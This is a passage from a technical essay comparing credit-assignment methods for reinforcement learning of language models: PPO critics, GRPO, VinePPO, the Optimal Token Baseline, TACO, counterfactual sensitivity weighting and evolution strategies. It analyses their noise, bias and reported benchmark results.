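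In the wording-habit example, ideal credit assigns zero credit to the 160 uses of "So" and "Thus". The choice of method moves the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4, and the push is +0.05 whichever method the model picks. If the other decisive tokens use different parameters, a single trajectory gives this push exactly, whereas the noise scale with a broadcast reward was 4,024 trajectories.

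### What a critic gets wrong

In PPO, generalized advantage estimation (GAE) turns the critic's predictions, $V_\phi(h)$, into advantages, with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that sets how far to trust them. With one final reward and no discounting,

$$\hat A_t \;=\; \sum_{k=t}^{T}\lambda^{k-t}\big[V_\phi(h_{k+1})-V_\phi(h_k)\big],$$

where $R$ takes the place of the prediction after the last token. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is the critic's estimate of the ideal change. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R-V_\phi(h_t)$, which uses the critic only as a baseline.

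At $\lambda=1$, a bad critic can add noise but not bias, because the only prediction used for a token's credit depends on the prefix before it. Below 1, predictions made after the token also count, and their errors can depend on the token. Suppose the critic overestimates the success rate of every solution that opens with "So" by two percentage points. If the model opens with "So" half the time and $\lambda=0$, "So" gets an average push of 0.005, the same as if it really raised the success rate by two points. A larger batch doesn't average this push out, because the error is systematic, even though the token is incidental.

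Critic errors that vary from prefix to prefix also make the noise grow with length again. If the critic's predictions are off by about 0.1, independently at each prefix, the predicted change across an incidental token has an error variance of 0.02. Over 16,000 tokens, these variances add up to 320. That is far less than the 4,000 from a broadcast reward at a success rate of one half, but far more than the ideal total of 0.25.

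The choice of $\lambda$ depends on trajectory length. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, the true reward has a weight of only about 0.00004 for a token 200 places from the end, so in long trajectories the credit for nearly every token comes from the critic alone. Wei and colleagues therefore used a rule from VAPO, an earlier system, which sets $\lambda = 1-1/(\alpha T)$. The weight of the true reward at the first token of a long trajectory is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. This weight is practically zero for $\alpha=0.1$, 0.14 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$.

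### How many trajectories does GRPO need to catch up?

A critic exchanges noise for bias, and a larger batch reduces only the noise. Wei and colleagues express this through the angle between a batch gradient and the true one. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average gradient and the true gradient, and $\nu$ its noise scale. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected cosine is approximately

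$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=500$, and GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$. With 1,024 trajectories, the expected cosine is 0.66 for PPO and 0.45 for GRPO. With 16,384, it is 0.79 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 5,700 trajectories. If longer trajectories multiplied both noise scales by 16 and left the biases unchanged, it would take 16 times as many trajectories for the two to be equal.

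They tested the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The tasks were Pendulum and HalfCheetah control, short mathematics problems and long terminal tasks. PPO led at the smallest batch sizes in every control setting except Pendulum with five actions, where GRPO led throughout. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 control comparisons. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO led or PPO no longer did.

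| Task | Length | PPO that relies heavily on its critic ($\alpha=0.1$) | PPO that relies on it lightly ($\alpha=1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
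| HalfCheetah | 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | Up to 4,096 tokens | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Up to 65,536 tokens | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 |

Longer horizons clearly favour the critic, but noise alone can't explain the size of the shift. In Pendulum, as the horizon grew, the batch size GRPO needed to catch up with the heavily critic-reliant version rose from 4, the smallest size tested, to 65,536, while GRPO's measured noise scale rose only 41-fold. That batch size also depends on how biased the critic is and how much noise it removes, and both probably changed with the horizon.

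In most cases, the HalfCheetah measurements support the view that a critic reduces noise but adds bias. PPO's average gradient was less well aligned than GRPO's at every checkpoint measured after the start of training, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons. A critic can therefore worsen alignment without reducing the gradient's noise.

In mathematics, the best PPO version led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512. With batches of 2,048, all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other. This near-tie is weaker evidence than the mathematics result, because 2,048 was the largest of only three batch sizes and each terminal run used a single training seed.

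Most of the critic's benefit may come from its role as a baseline. In the control tasks, scored from 0 to 1, PPO with $\lambda=1$ came within 0.004 of the version that relied lightly on the critic at every batch size. If estimating each action's own effect had helped much, removing that estimate should have lowered the score more.

Whether a critic saves compute depends on the number of trajectories per update. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 trajectories per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. Unlike the policy, these critics had access to the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and to the grading tests and the target state in the terminal tasks. The extra information doesn't bias a baseline as long as it doesn't depend on the token the model is about to sample, but it makes prediction easier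 than it would be for an ordinary critic.

### Sampling fresh continuations

Another way to estimate $V$, without a critic, is to sample several continuations from a prefix, as researchers do to find decisive tokens. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) uses this method during training. It estimates $V$ at the boundaries between reasoning steps and credits each step with the estimated change in $V$.

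Fresh continuations give unbiased estimates. A step that doesn't change the chance of success gets credit that averages to zero, because continuations sampled after it succeed as often as those sampled before it. But a single estimate is noisy, with a variance of 0.25/9 for nine continuations at a prefix where $V$ is one half. The difference between two such estimates has a variance of 0.056, about 4.5 times smaller than the 0.25 of a broadcast reward.

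This reduction requires a lot of extra text. If a 16,000-token trajectory has 50 steps, sampling nine continuations from each boundary, at half the full length on average, takes 3.6 million tokens, or 225 times the length of the trajectory itself. Using those tokens for 225 more ordinary trajectories would cut the noise variance about 226-fold instead of 4.5-fold. Sampling more continuations per prefix isn't more efficient, because the noise falls only as fast as the amount of text grows. Training on the continuations as well would recover much of the lost efficiency.

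When no other trajectory visits a late prefix, only fresh continuations sampled from it can show whether a particular step there helped. These continuations are most useful at a few prefixes where the model faces an unusual and important choice.

Kazemnejad and colleagues reported that VinePPO beat PPO and other baselines on grade-school and competition mathematics, and that it reached PPO's best accuracy with up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less time. The solutions were short compared with current reasoning trajectories, so the continuations took little compute. PPO's critic was also weak, ranking alternative next steps barely better than chance. The result shows that good estimates of $V$ can beat poor ones, but VinePPO's compute rises steeply with length, because a longer trajectory has more steps and each continuation is longer.

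### A separate baseline for every position

The Optimal Token Baseline, which kept training stable in the collapse experiments, needs neither a critic nor continuations. At each position $t$, it replaces the group's average reward with a weighted average:

$$B_t \;=\; \frac{\sum_i R_i\,W_{i,t}}{\sum_i W_{i,t}},\qquad W_{i,t}=\sum_{j\le t}\|s_{i,j}\|^2 .$$

A trajectory that has made many uncertain choices so far counts for more. The squared scores come from the logit formula, so the method adds almost no computation. But $B_t$ is the same for every trajectory in the group at position $t$, whether the solution is nearly finished and correct or has gone wrong, so it doesn't estimate the effect of any particular token.

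Li and colleagues, who proposed the method, report that groups of 4 performed about as well as groups of 32, while training used 66% less text for single-turn reasoning and 68% less with tools. With groups of 16, the best AIME 2025 score was 30.3%, compared with 25.3% for GRPO. With tools and a different model, the best score was 28.1%, compared with 18.5% for GRPO.

Lower gradient variance is unlikely to explain why groups of 4 could match groups of 32. Suppose half the trajectories succeed, and failures have $r$ times the total squared score of successes. If cross terms are small, the variance with the best baseline is $4r/(1+r)^2$ times the variance with the plain average. For $r=2$, that is an 11% reduction. An eightfold reduction would require $r$ to be about 30.

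A simpler explanation is that training with smaller batches needs less text. With Adam and a fixed learning rate, the number of trajectories needed should grow with the square root of the batch size. A batch one-eighth the size would then need about 65% less text, close to the reported figures. This assumes that both runs used the same learning rate and number of prompts. If so, the new baseline helped mainly by preventing the collapse that otherwise occurred with small groups.

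The accumulated weights don't follow from the derivation alone. For a baseline that depends only on position, with one final reward, the exact optimum is

$$B_t^{*} \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,(s_1+\dots+s_T)\cdot s_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2}.$$

The weight on each reward is the overlap between the token's score and the whole trajectory's summed score. This overlap can be negative. To derive $W_{i,t}$, Li and colleagues assume that scores within a trajectory tend to point in similar directions, and replace the overlaps with the total squared score. They then assume that trajectories from one prompt have nearly the same squared score over their remaining tokens. The result mixes the accumulated-weight baseline with the plain average, and they drop the plain average.

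Both assumptions are doubtful. The first conflicts with the cancellation of cross terms between scores. The second conflicts with the paper's plots, which show trajectories with low accumulated scores overtaking others later, so the remaining amounts aren't nearly equal. The method may still work well, but "optimal" describes the exact formula, not the one used in training.

The mean in the practical version is also slightly off zero. A trajectory's own reward enters $B_t$ with a weight that includes the current token's squared score, so a surprising token slightly shrinks its own advantage. Suppose four trajectories have each accumulated a squared score of 100, and the next word is an incidental choice between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the prefix's chance of success is 30 percentage points above the baseline, the resulting push is as large as if the more likely word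 raised the success rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Leaving a trajectory's own reward out of its baseline would remove this effect.

### Giving some tokens less weight

Another family of methods keeps the broadcast advantage but multiplies it by a weight for each token. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues) bases the weight on how much a token influences the model's final answer, which is estimated by perturbing tokens. Other methods use signals that take less compute but are less closely tied to the outcome.

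*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Tail-Aware Credit Calibration (TACO), which targets unexpectedly rare tokens. TACO flags a token if its probability is below $0.01\,e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution. This threshold is about 1% when the model is nearly certain what comes next, and 0.1% when there are ten equally likely options. In successful trajectories, TACO shrinks the credit for flagged tokens, but to no less than a tenth of its original value. It does not change negative credit.

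The reason for seeking finer credit is that correct solutions contain stray words and errors, which then receive positive credit. Lou and colleagues had a language model mark local errors in successful trajectories over the first 50 updates of a GRPO run, and found between 1,942 and 3,119 affected tokens at each checkpoint. This count shows that such tokens persist, but not that training reinforces them, because a harmless error also receives negative credit in failed trajectories, which balances the positive credit.

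TACO upsets that balance. Consider an incidental token with probability $\varepsilon$ and weight $w$, after a prefix with chance of success $q$, and let the baseline be $b$. Its average push becomes

$$-\,q(1-b)\,(1-w)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

For a token with a probability of 0.1% in a context where the next token is nearly certain, the weight is about 0.19. If $q$ and $b$ are both one half, TACO penalizes the token as strongly as if it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. TACO therefore penalizes improbable text whether or not that text lowers the success rate.

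The penalty may be why the method works. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, TACO averaged 31.8% accuracy over eight benchmarks and GRPO averaged 28.6%, with three runs each. Lou and colleagues also tried variants that choose the affected tokens differently. Some of these variants keep the average incidental credit at zero.

| Rule for reducing positive credit | Average accuracy (%) | Average push on incidental tokens, apart from clipping |
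|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 28.6 | Zero |
| Random tokens, at TACO's rate and strength | 27.0 | Zero |
| Weight based only on entropy | 28.5 | Zero |
| TACO's tokens, with no positive credit at all | 29.1 | Against rare tokens |
| Weight based only on the token's probability | 29.8 | Against rare tokens |
| TACO | 31.7 | Against rare tokens |

The rules that discourage rare tokens all did better than GRPO, and none of the others did. Each variant has only one figure, so the smaller gaps could be chance. Rare tokens have large scores, so shrinking their credit also reduces noise. TACO's accuracy kept rising when training ran for twice as long, while GRPO's levelled off and then fell.

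*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) looks for tokens whose probability depends on the solution's expected outcome. It keeps 400 trajectories fixed and recomputes each token's probability after telling the model either that the solution is correct and brilliant or that it is wrong and terrible. If the changes in probability carried information about which tokens deserved credit, praise and blame should have moved a token's probability in opposite directions. But among tokens whose probability shifted noticeably under both messages, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction both times.

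The large shifts fell mostly on wording that the model could easily replace, such as "So", "But", "Wait" and "Therefore". Digits, equals signs and plus signs hardly shifted. A small shift doesn't mean a digit is decisive, because many digits are almost certain given the calculation before them, and no message about quality would move them. The scores of these digits are small anyway. The test identifies wording with real alternatives, where much of the incidental noise should be.

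Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation multiplies the credit of sensitive tokens by a factor that can fall as low as 0.8, then rescales the weights so that they average 1 in each trajectory. It scored best on all five benchmarks with both models. On AIME 2025, the smaller model scored 43.6% when trained with this method and 36.7% with GRPO.

This method uses the same weight for successes and failures, which avoids TACO's one-sided push, but the weight still depends on which token the model chose. Ignoring the rescaling, the average credit of an incidental token is

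$$(q-b)\;\mathbb{E}[w\,s_t\mid h].$$

The last factor is nonzero when the options have different weights. Suppose the baseline is one half, "Wait" has a weight of 0.8, and an equally likely alternative has a weight of 1. From a prefix that succeeds 80% of the time, training favours the alternative as though it raised the success rate by six percentage points. From a prefix that succeeds 20% of the time, training favours "Wait" by the same amount. As with division by length, these effects partly cancel across prefixes.

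A weight that depends only on the prefix would keep incidental credit at zero on average, because it multiplies the credit for every possible next token equally. Entropy is one such weight, as long as training doesn't rescale it by a total that depends on later tokens. Such a weight would still change how much the model learns from different decisive tokens, so the update would no longer follow the gradient of the success rate.

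It isn't clear that noise reduction explains the gains in this case either. Raising the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20% also beat GRPO, although that should increase the noise. Lowering the weight by up to 50% or 100% made training collapse, with reward falling towards zero. He and colleagues suggest that replaceable words still need enough credit to keep the text coherent. It's also unclear from the experiments why small changes in either direction would help, and the benchmark table doesn't include the spread across training runs.

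### Perturbing parameters instead of tokens

Evolution strategies avoid token credit altogether. They add a random vector $\sigma\epsilon$ to the model's parameters, let the altered model write whole trajectories, and move the original parameters towards the alterations that scored well. With a baseline $b$, one trial contributes

$$\hat g \;=\; (R-b)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}.$$

This formula contains no sum over tokens. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans et al., 2017) argues that the noise therefore doesn't depend on the number of actions, which makes the method attractive for long tasks.

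The wording-habit example has only one parameter, so evolution strategies are easy to compare with token credit. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a baseline of one half, evolution strategies give a mean squared estimate of 1 and an average push of about 0.047, slightly below the true 0.05 because the method averages over altered models. Their noise scale is about 450 trials at both 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. For token credit it was 274 trials at 1,000 tokens and 4,024 at 16,000, so evolution strategies are somewhat noisier at the shorter length and about nine times less noisy at the longer one.

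A language model has billions of parameters, and every trial perturbs all of them. Along any one direction in parameter space, evolution strategies are quieter than token credit if

$$\sigma^2\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(s_t\cdot u)^2\big] \;>\; 1,$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction. The left side measures how much a typical perturbation along $u$ changes the distribution of whole trajectories. It grows with length, which favours evolution strategies. But the altered model must still write sensible text, and small changes also accumulate over a longer trajectory. If $\sigma^2$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/T$ to prevent this, the variance grows linearly with length again.

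*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu et al., 2025) fine-tuned every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per update, and reported higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on the CountDown number puzzle. Until then, many researchers had assumed that language models have too many parameters for the method to work. A population of 30 can work only if many different directions improve the reward, or if errors in most directions hardly affect the reward.

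Errors that don't affect the training reward can still damage other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies Lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolutionary strategies came close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning with similar compute, but changed the parameters far more and made the model lose more of its earlier abilities.
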